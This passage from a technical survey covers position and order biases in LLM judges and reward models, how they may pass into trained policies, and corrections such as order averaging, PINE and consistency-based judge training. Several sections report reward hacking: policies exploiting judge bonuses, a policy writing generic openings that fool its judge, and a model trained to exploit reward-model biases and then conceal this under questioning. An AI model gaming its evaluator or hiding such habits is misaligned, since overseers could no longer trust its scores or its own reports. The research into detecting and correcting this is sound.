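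*Writing-Zero* describes training on verdicts of this kind. The algorithm randomly picks one response from each group as the reference. The others earn +1 if the judge scores them above the reference and −1 if not, and the algorithm does not subtract the group's mean. It discards very one-sided groups, which for a group of 16 means those with at least 13 identical verdicts. This filter is meant to catch unusually strong or weak references. It would also catch many groups in which slot preference decided nearly every verdict, but groups affected by a milder preference would get through.

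Shuffling the slots separately for each comparison makes the position bonus vary within a group, but which response gets it is random and doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. Over many prompts the bonuses average out, so they make training noisier without pushing the policy in a consistent direction.

### The policy chooses where content goes

A bonus for how a response is arranged does not average out in this way. If an evaluator favours responses that open with their conclusion, such a response gets the bonus whichever slot it occupies, so shuffling the candidates does not remove the preference.

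The formula behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows how far a small preference could go. If two arrangements of the same content differ in reward by $\delta$, training multiplies the odds between them by

$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model opens with its conclusion in 10% of responses, and the evaluator scores those responses 0.2 higher. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal share is 45%. With $\beta=0.05$, it is 86%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but it pushes the share in the same direction.

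Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arrangements the model already produces. If 10% of samples open with the conclusion and the evaluator's bonus for doing so outweighs every other difference, 57% of the selected samples will open that way when N is 8, and 81% when N is 16.

### Biases that researchers have followed into a policy

The best evidence that a policy learns an evaluator's superficial preferences is about formatting, so it applies to position only by analogy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed responses containing bold text or lists from a set of about 71,600 preference pairs. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had one of these formats. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in format.

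| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create the preference because they all pushed it in the same direction. Labelling with a fixed slot order carries the same risk because its errors also share a direction. As with the identity statements, win rates between otherwise identical texts overstate the preference.

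Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models in several selection and training methods. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, choosing the best of 256 samples instead of taking a single sample raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model without added pairs also raised both shares, though usually by less.

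The training experiments started from a Llama 3 model that rarely used bold text. The table shows how often each trained policy used the two formats. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates responses, scores them and trains on the result. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
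| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

One round of DPO used as many prompts as the three iterative rounds together, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. In each new round, the policy produces more formatted responses, and the reward model again scores them higher.

The added pairs were probably not the only cause of the increase. Other researchers had earlier trained a model by iterative DPO from the same starting point with an ordinary reward model, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its responses. The table is good evidence that repeated training amplifies a preference for formatting, but weaker evidence about how much a few hundred biased pairs contribute.

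Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled the source of the bias more tightly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO on a judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following data set and a health data set, for a total of eight runs.

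The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478, and its real performance suffered. The policy trained on the health data with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't exploit the bonus in the other two runs because the feature was rare in those tasks. This fits how GRPO works, because if no response in a group has the feature, none gets the bonus, and the policy has nothing to learn from. Exploitation also tended to begin earlier when the feature was correlated with good responses at the start of training. Exploitation spread more slowly for the fixed format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when directly asked.

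An arrangement such as opening with the conclusion is not rare or difficult, so these results suggest that a policy would find a bonus for it early in training. The study did not test this prediction, since all four of its features concerned wording or format.

Measuring an evaluator's errors only before training may understate them. *Checking the Checkers* reports a run with a weak medical judge in which the policy kept earning credit for additional rubric criteria. The undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65% during training, but showed no such trend with a strong judge. A position effect could grow in the same way if the policy moved towards the arrangements that the evaluator judges least accurately.

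A policy can also learn to exploit biases more generally. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Llama 3.3 70B to do so in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, including a preference for responses that end with film recommendations. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited as many of the listed biases as possible. The trained model also exploited five biases they had kept out of the DPO data.

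This experiment is a weaker analogy for position effects than the formatting experiments are. The documents described the biases to the model, and a classifier that counted exploited biases replaced a real reward model. The experiment shows that a policy given a description of its evaluator's preferences can go from exploiting some of them to exploiting others as well, but not that it would discover a position effect unaided. After further training to conceal the behaviour, the model almost never disclosed it under automated questioning, so asking a policy about its habits may not reveal them.

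### How trained models open and close their answers

*Writing-Zero* provides the closest measurement for endings. It trained the same base model once with a scalar reward model and once with a pairwise judge, then measured how much text each resulting policy appended to explain or praise its own work.

| Model | Mean length of response | Mean length of appended explanation | Explanation's share |
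|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained with a pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The difference is large, but the two trained policies used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the evaluator may not account for all of it. Some of the scalar-trained policy's output had degenerated into gibberish. The researchers did not score the same explanations at the start of the responses, so the scalar reward model may have rewarded self-praise wherever it appeared.

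Zhang and colleagues tested whether evaluators prefer responses with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" to those without one. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the affirmative version in 88.75% of pairs, while three open reward models did so in 28.5% to 59.5%. The training experiments tracked only bold text and lists, so the effect of these preferences on a policy's first words remains unknown.

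*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy collapsed into writing short, generic opening lines that its judge accepted as correct answers.

A habitual opening can develop without any bias in the evaluator, even though DPO changes a model's predictions most at the first tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that learned through reinforcement learning to start its solutions with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model, which had not had this training, start with the same word and continue by itself, it recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training. An unbiased evaluator can reward an opening that leads to better solutions, so a change in a model's openings after training does not by itself show that the evaluator was biased.

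Nobody appears to have measured a position effect in an evaluator, trained a policy on that evaluator's scores, and checked whether the policy rearranged its responses to match. Work on other biases offers a design for such a study. *BiasReducer* (2026) trained policies on an original reward model and on an edited version with less bias, keeping the starting model, prompts, drift penalty and schedule the same. It then checked the policies for verbosity, unsupported confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) split prompts by whether a reward model favoured sycophantic responses, to test whether best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured it.

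To test whether a position effect reaches the policy, a researcher could reorder sentences that don't depend on each other in many responses and record how much the reward changes on each prompt. The researcher would then train one policy on the original reward model and another on a version without the effect. If the effect reaches the policy, the two policies should put their conclusions, caveats and mistakes in different places, especially on the prompts where reordering changed the reward most.

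## Which corrections work without retraining the evaluator?

Averaging a judge's verdicts over several orders is the most dependable correction. It works for competing answers and for rubrics, and its main drawback is that it requires extra calls to the judge. Changing the model's internal computation can also remove order effects, but the results vary more across models. None of the studies behind these methods tested a correction for the order of content inside a response.

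### Averaging over both orders

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that answer P wins when it comes first and when it comes second. In the slot-preference model, with quality gap $d$ and slot preference $b$, averaging their log-odds gives

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]=\tfrac12\big[(d+b)+(d-b)\big]=d.$$

The slot preference cancels exactly, however large it is, and $\sigma(d)$ gives the probability that an unbiased judge would have reported.

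Averaging the probabilities themselves is simpler but does not cancel the preference. With a quality gap of 0.5 and a slot preference of 1, P wins with probability 0.818 when it comes first and 0.378 when it comes second. The mean is 0.598, while an unbiased judge would give 0.622. In general,

$$\frac{p+q}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\sinh d}{2(\cosh d+\cosh b)},$$

where $\sinh$ and $\cosh$ are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. The last term has the same sign as $d$ and shrinks as the slot preference grows in either direction. Averaged probabilities are therefore enough for picking a winner, but as training labels they understate the quality gap.

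The drawback of averaging log-odds is that extreme probabilities dominate the result. If a judge gives P a 99.9% chance in one order and 5% in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 88%, while averaging the probabilities gives 52%. The 88% figure is right if the model holds, but not if the judge is simply overconfident.

The slot preference can differ from pair to pair and still cancel, because the method compares each pair only with itself. A preference whose size changes when the answers trade places does not fully cancel. Suppose the judge adds 1.0 to P's log-odds when P comes first, but only 0.4 to Q's when Q comes first. The average is then $d+0.3$, and a swap test cannot distinguish the extra 0.3 from a real difference in quality.

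Another method is to estimate a typical $b$ from a sample of swapped pairs and subtract it from verdicts given in one order. This nearly halves the number of calls compared with judging every pair in both orders, but it doesn't correct for differences between each pair's bias and the typical value. It would do almost nothing for GPT-5 nano, whose reversals in the legal cases favored each slot about equally often.

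Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. For a list of five answers, five rotations are enough to put every answer in every slot once. But rotations leave most answers next to the same neighbours, so they would not remove an effect that depends on which answers are adjacent.

### Ties or combined probabilities

Counting a disagreement as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did for MT-Bench, also stops the slot from deciding the winner, but it ignores how strongly the judge preferred each answer. In the example above, a judge that reports only its more probable verdict picks the first slot both times, so the result is a tie even though the two probabilities together favour P.

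*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how much this reduces accuracy. The judges wrote a short explanation, then chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The researchers either took the most probable verdict in each order and combined the two, or averaged the probabilities across both orders and took the most probable verdict. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

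Averaging first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o gained less than half a percentage point on each benchmark because its verdicts contradicted each other much less often, leaving few disagreements to resolve.

Averaging Llama's probabilities and then forcing a winner raised the mean squared error of its predictions on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner is a larger error than a tie. Keeping the averaged probabilities without picking a winner lowered the error to 0.222 and did not reduce accuracy. Ties remain a reasonable choice when the judge's provider does not release probabilities.

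### How many rubric orderings are enough?

The equivalent of the swap for a rubric is to shuffle the score descriptions and average the scores across orderings. Xu and colleagues measured how much this improved correlation with human ratings as they added orderings. For judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. For five of the six judges, random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, however many orderings were tested. Repeating the usual order ten times at temperature 0 gave only 8% of the improvement.

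These figures are close to what averaging alone would predict. If each ordering adds an independent error to the score, averaging $K$ orderings leaves $1/K$ of the error's variance. Three orderings would then achieve 74% of the variance reduction that ten would, and five would achieve 89%. But the reported percentages measure agreement with people, not the share of position bias removed. Three random orderings can leave some of that bias in place, because the same description can easily come last twice.

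Changing the prompt was a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues estimated the strength of the position preference under several prompts, with these average changes:

| Change to the prompt | Change in position preference |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the order of the options | −1% |
| Re-scoring after seeing an earlier score | −6% |
| Step-by-step check | −8% |
| Worked reference points for both ends of the scale | −34% |

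More reasoning did not reliably correct position bias either. On HANNA, the statistic measuring how unevenly GPT-OSS-20B chose positions fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

Shuffling the criteria also works, and random and balanced orders again gave nearly the same agreement with people. It cannot correct slot effects or content-order effects, because it changes neither the other candidates nor the response itself.

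Scoring with three orderings takes three times as much compute, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the judge may score eight or more responses to each prompt. A developer using GRPO could instead use one random ordering per prompt for the whole group. Score shifts shared by the group would then cancel, leaving only the shifts that differ between responses, as noise.

### Using the judge's probabilities

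A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number, but most evaluation tools keep only the most probable one. Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both responses score 7 by the usual method, but their mean scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on four judges, with and without written reasoning, for both single responses and pairs. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored single responses on RewardBench without reasoning, using the mean raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% and GPT-4o's from 84.0% to 88.0%.

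Breaking ties accounted for 6.7 points of this 7.1-point gain. Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response on 69% of those. Taking the mean therefore doesn't correct any order effect by itself, but it is useful here because it gives graded judgments, which a developer can then average over slots or rubric orderings.

Written reasoning makes those judgments more all-or-nothing. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers on RewardBench, swapping their order changed the probability it gave an answer by an average of 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without, but the average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without.

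If every difference between the two orders were either 0 or 1, the average difference and the average squared difference would be equal. With reasoning, they are nearly equal, so GPT-4o must have given almost the same verdict in both orders on most pairs and almost completely reversed its verdict on about 8%. Without reasoning, it had more small differences, which averaging the verdicts from both orders can correct. Reasoning increased the average squared difference in every pairwise setting that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested, though in one case only from 0.172 to 0.174.

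Dropping the judge's reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5%, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 87.3% to 85.9%. It also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 74.2% to 68.6%. Villuri and colleagues found that reading the verdict from the first token can also be misleading.

Longer lists gave a different result. When GPT-4o ranked the six answers to each MT-Bench question, writing out the pairwise comparisons first made the ranking depend less on the order of the answers but lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 83.7%. These results come from 2024 models that wrote short explanations and may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

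### Removing slot order from the attention step

Averaging corrects the verdict after the judge has produced it. PINE, short for position-invariant inference, changes the computation so that exchanging the answers cannot affect the verdict in the first place. It comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced order effects to causal attention and position embeddings. The developer marks where each candidate answer begins and ends, and the method then changes every attention layer:

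1. Tokens in each answer can attend to all the tokens in the other answers, including answers that come later in the prompt. Within an answer, each token still attends only to itself and earlier tokens, since otherwise the model would lose the order of the words.
2. When the model processes an answer, it treats that answer as the last one in the list. Each answer therefore gets the same treatment, whichever slot it occupies.
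3. The model calculates how much attention the current answer would pay to each of the others if position embeddings played no part. It divides by the length of the other answer, because longer answers would otherwise appear more important.
4. The model assigns positions by these importance scores, with the most important answer closest. It does the same for the tokens of the verdict, which come after all the answers.

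Nothing in these steps uses the original order of the answers. The first layer starts from word representations that do not depend on order, and each later layer keeps them that way, so the output is the same for every order. The proof requires an answer's text to stay the same when the answer moves. If the label "A" stays with the first slot, a preference for that letter can still affect the output.

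Letting the answers attend to each other improves accuracy. An earlier method, parallel context windows, also removes slot effects, but does so by blocking attention between the answers and giving them all the same positions. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% with that method and 73.4% with PINE, which allows that attention.

The table compares PINE with ordinary judging on the same questions. The average column is the mean of the two fixed-order results.

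| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
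| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report gains averaging about 7 points over the shuffled runs. But some shuffled results are strangely low. Shuffling should give an accuracy close to the average of the two fixed orders, yet Llama 3 8B scored lower when shuffled than in either fixed order. Something besides order probably differed between the runs.

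PINE's mean gain over the average of the fixed orders is about 3.5 points on reasoning questions and less than one point on the whole benchmark. Qwen1.5 72B scored below that average on both when using PINE. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained.

On reasoning questions, averaging over both orders gave 69.0% accuracy for Llama 3 8B and 58.2% for Qwen1.5 7B, 4 to 5 points below PINE. On the whole benchmark, PINE led by less than one point for both models. Its accuracy advantage over averaging may therefore be limited to reasoning questions.

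PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging on pairs, which is about as long as judging both orders. It produces one explanation instead of two that may conflict, but it requires access to the model's attention layers, so it can't be used with closed models. On a question-answering task with 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as an ordinary run, though testing every order of 20 documents would be impossible in practice.

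The method addresses slot order but not the order of sentences within each answer. It could in principle also treat a rubric's score descriptions as interchangeable segments, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Disabling the attention heads that carry a slot preference is another internal correction, but in Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests it usually left about half or more of the bias.

### Removing a position direction from a reward model

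If a direction in a scalar reward model's final hidden states encodes position, removing the component along that direction should stop position from affecting the reward. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models that favoured options at particular places in the user's question.

For free-form questions, they collected hidden states for correct answers whose option came first in the question and for correct answers whose option came last. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. If $u$ is the resulting direction, the corrected hidden state and reward are

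$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u,\qquad r'=w\cdot h'.$$

Suppose the hidden state for a response is (2, 3) when its option comes first and (2, 5) when it comes last, and the position direction is (0, 1). With weights of (1, 0.5), the rewards are 3.5 and 4.5. The correction removes the component along the position direction, so both states become (2, 0) and both rewards become 2.

Multiple-choice questions needed a separate direction for each of the four answer positions. Fein and colleagues made these directions perpendicular to each other before removing them. In either format, the correction is equivalent to changing the reward weights once, so scoring requires no extra computation.

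The table shows the effect in percentage points before and after the correction. For multiple choice, the effect is the spread across the four places; for free-form questions, it is the gap between first and last place. PlausibleQA is a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

| Reward model | Multiple choice, GSM8K | Multiple choice, PlausibleQA | Free-form, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
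| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 26.7 → 2.7 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 14.3 → 13.5 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 7.5 → 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 24.3 → 19.1 |

On these tests, the correction removed most of the effect in DeBERTa, the oldest model, but usually made little difference in the newer models. A few effects grew, including Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap on free-form MMLU questions, which rose from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

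A further test suggests why the newer models resisted correction. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict an option's position from the final hidden state, deleted the direction it used, and trained another. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.524, close to chance, so one direction held nearly all the position information that a linear classifier could find. Yet the reward still depended on position. An option's position may affect how well earlier layers work out the answer. If so, the final state contains a less accurate judgment, which deleting position information cannot repair.

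Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa accounted for most of the drop, falling from 26.4% to 24.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four responses. The other four models changed by 0.7 points or less.

The correction can still change the size of the rewards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it reduced the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 6.9. In RLHF, the same drift penalty would then hold the policy closer to its starting point, unless the algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does.

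These results concern options in the user's question, so they do not show that the method corrects for the order of candidate answers, rubric entries or content inside a response. The same method could produce a direction for content order from pairs of responses that contain the same sentences in different orders.

### Calibration and reward-head edits

Post-hoc reward calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. It estimates how reward varies with a measurable feature across many responses, then subtracts that trend. Fein and colleagues used a 2025 version for length as a comparison and did not test it on position.

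Across responses to all prompts together, their calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average correlation was about 0.10 before calibration and 0.116 after. Removing a length direction from the hidden states reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.035. Because best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, a calibration for position would also need to be tested within prompts.

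*BiasReducer* edits the weights that turn the final hidden state into a reward. It learns a separate edit for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each, it chooses the edit that changes rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. On a new data set, it applies the edits for the attributes that affect the rewards most.

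The version that combines several edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks of superficial preferences, averaged over five reward models. Neither the seven attributes nor the three benchmarks include position, so these results don't show whether the edits reduce order effects.

Extending *BiasReducer* to content order would require a measure of position, such as the share of the text before the conclusion, and rewrites that change only that position. The edit would also need a limit, because an early conclusion can be a legitimate reason to score a response higher.

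## Can an evaluator be trained to ignore position?

Training makes a judge less sensitive to the order of two answers, but it does not remove the effect. After training aimed at the problem, the most consistent pairwise judges still changed their verdict on about 15% to 20% of hard pairs when the order was swapped. Some of the improvement comes from judges giving the same wrong verdict in both orders.

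### Reasoning judges can still depend on order

Training a judge to reason before it decides is not enough to make it ignore position. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges, called RRMs, that write out a long chain of reasoning before choosing between two responses. In reinforcement learning, an RRM receives +1 for choosing the better response and −1 otherwise. Its prompt includes an instruction not to let the order of the responses bias its choice, but the reward does not depend on whether it reaches the same verdict in both orders.

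*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which introduces the judge Rubric-ARM, tested RRM-7B and several other judges on six sets of pairs. Each judge evaluated every set in one fixed order, in the reverse order and in a random mixture. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, and the gap between each judge's best and worst arrangements, averaged across the six sets.

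| Judge | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, reversed | Average gap, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8% | 29.6% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B, built on DeepSeek | 54.7% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen2.5 | 50.4% | 54.8% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 67.2% | 70.8% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0% | 71.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval changed by 46 points, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of the pairs. It scored 51.0% in the random mixture, no better than guessing, so it had little besides position to base its verdicts on. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where it scored 77.7%, its accuracy changed by only 8.2 points.

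The two RM-R1 judges also reason before they decide, but their gaps are much smaller, so not all reasoning judges strongly prefer one slot as RRM-7B does. However, a small gap shows only that the flips did not mostly favour one slot, and both RM-R1 judges had near chance accuracy on PPE-IFEval.

### Why balanced training data is not enough

Developers of earlier judges tried to prevent position bias through the training data. Some balanced the data so that the better response came first half the time, and others included every pair in both orders. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) compared 11 judges and found that consistency still fell as the tasks got harder. CompassJudger-7B, whose developers had balanced its data, changed its verdict on 31% of the pairs in JudgeBench when the responses were swapped.

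Balanced data stops a judge from earning extra reward by favoring one position, but it doesn't penalize the judge for doing so. The table compares the average reward from three ways of guessing, under two rules, when a judge cannot tell which of two responses is better.

| How the judge guesses | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both orders are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 0.5 | 0 |
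| Picks at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Picks the same response in both orders, such as the longer one | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the usual rule, all three guesses earn the same reward, so training does not favor replacing a slot preference. Under the stricter rule, a slot preference earns no reward, and the best strategy is to guess consistently from content, even if the guess has nothing to do with quality.

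### Rewarding only verdicts that are right in both orders

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges with the stricter rule. They built 22,000 preference pairs without human labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. Each pair appeared in both orders within the same training batch, and the judge received a reward of 1 only if it chose the better response both times.

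The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, measured on about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers from PPE, a benchmark for evaluators.

| Training | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, other order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
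| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training the judge on both orders did not change the flip rate on this benchmark, while making the reward stricter cut it by 8.1 points. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, however, training on both orders lowered the flip rate from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the stricter reward lowered it only slightly more, to 26.0%, a difference of about six pairs.

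The judge in the last row was almost equally accurate in the two orders, yet it changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs.

The stricter reward did not make the judge more accurate on average. If a judge is right in both orders on a share $c$ of pairs and flips on a share $f$, its accuracy averaged over the two orders is

$$c+\frac{f}{2},$$

because a flipped pair yields one right verdict and one wrong one. When $f$ falls and average accuracy stays the same, half of the flips that disappear become right in both orders and the other half become wrong in both. That is roughly what happened here. The flip rate fell by 8.1 points, the share right in both orders rose by 4.8, and most of the remainder must have become consistent errors. The split is approximate, because the published figures for the judge trained without the stricter reward don't quite add up.

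A more capable starting model helped more than the stricter reward did. With both-order data and the ordinary reward, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 21.9% of the PPE pairs, compared with 36.8% for the 8B judge. Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) later built judges on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One flipped on 14.5% of pairs. Another, which also learned to score responses separately, was about two points more accurate in either order but flipped on 17.0%, so accuracy and consistency do not always improve together.

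### Training a judge to score one response at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that sees one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Training rewards the judge when it gives the better response in a pair the higher score. This judge can't favor a position, but it can give two responses the same score. The 8B version was right on 53.8% of the PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%.

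Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the single-response judge does better by this stricter measure. But its advantage nearly disappears if a tie counts as half a correct answer, as a flip does in average accuracy. It then scores 58.5%, and the pairwise judge scores 58.3%. The single-response judge gives a definite verdict more often, but the extra verdicts are wrong about as often as they are right. Its scores can also still depend on the order of the rubric or of the content within the response.

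### Comparing verdicts across the two orders

When a judge sees both orders as separate examples, nothing in ordinary training links them. Xu and colleagues link them by changing how GRPO calculates the advantage, the number that decides whether training makes a verdict more or less likely. For each pair, the judge produces 32 verdicts, 16 in each order. Every verdict gets a reward $R$, and its advantage is

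$$A=\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R_{\text{both}})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\text{both}})}+\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R_{\text{order}})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\text{order}})}.$$

The first term compares a verdict with all 32, and the second compares it with the 16 from the same order.

The difference is clearest for a judge that always picks the first slot. All 16 verdicts are right when the better response comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO compares verdicts only within an order, where they all get the same reward, so the pair gives no training signal. The joint term gives the 16 right verdicts an advantage of +1 and the 16 wrong ones −1, so training discourages picking the first slot when the better response is in the second.

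The joint term alone barely changed the judge. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge that does very well in one order and badly in the other. Its weakest outputs in the good order still beat the joint average, so training reinforces them, which the second term corrects.

Xu and colleagues further trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics and logical reading questions. The table divides the JudgeBench results by whether the verdict was right in both orders, wrong in both, or flipped. Average accuracy counts a flip as half right.

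| Training | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flipped | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| GRPO, balanced order | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 62.9% |
| GRPO with the joint term | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 66.3% |

Including every pair twice made the judge more consistent, but mostly because it gave the wrong answer in both orders more often, and its average accuracy fell. Training also took twice as long as with the other two methods. The joint term produced the fewest flips and the highest accuracy. It raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7.7 points, but average accuracy by only 1.6. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that Xu and colleagues built, the gains were 7.4 and 1.4 points.

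JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, and the study reports one training run per method, so the smaller differences may be noise. The drop in flips is convincing because the two benchmarks agree on it.

Training a model to imitate another judge worked less well. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on judgments written by Llama 3.1 70B, with the correct labels balanced between positions, its flip rate rose from 31% to 37%.

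The training lowered the judge's scores outside reasoning, from 83.3% to 77.8% on a benchmark of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on one of long answers to open questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to specialising the judge in reasoning. A version that started from a weaker model improved on both benchmarks.

### Self-training on the judge's own agreement

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge on labels that it produces itself. The judge compares the same two responses eight times. A verdict for the first response counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1, and $s_{\text{now}}$ is the average. The method also averages the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds, which gives $s_{\text{past}}$. The new label is

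$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{now}}+s_{\text{past}}).$$

If five of the eight verdicts favour the second response, $s_{\text{now}}$ is 0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the first, $s_{\text{past}}$ is −0.33. The sum is negative, so the label stays with the first response. Including the earlier labels makes it harder for one round of noisy verdicts to overturn a label.

The reward is +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for one that contradicts it. A matching verdict gets a further 0.1 if its written explanation is among those most similar to the judge's other explanations of the same pair.

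Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used human labels to select the data. They removed the examples that the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B was right in both orders. The comparison model learned from human labels by ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
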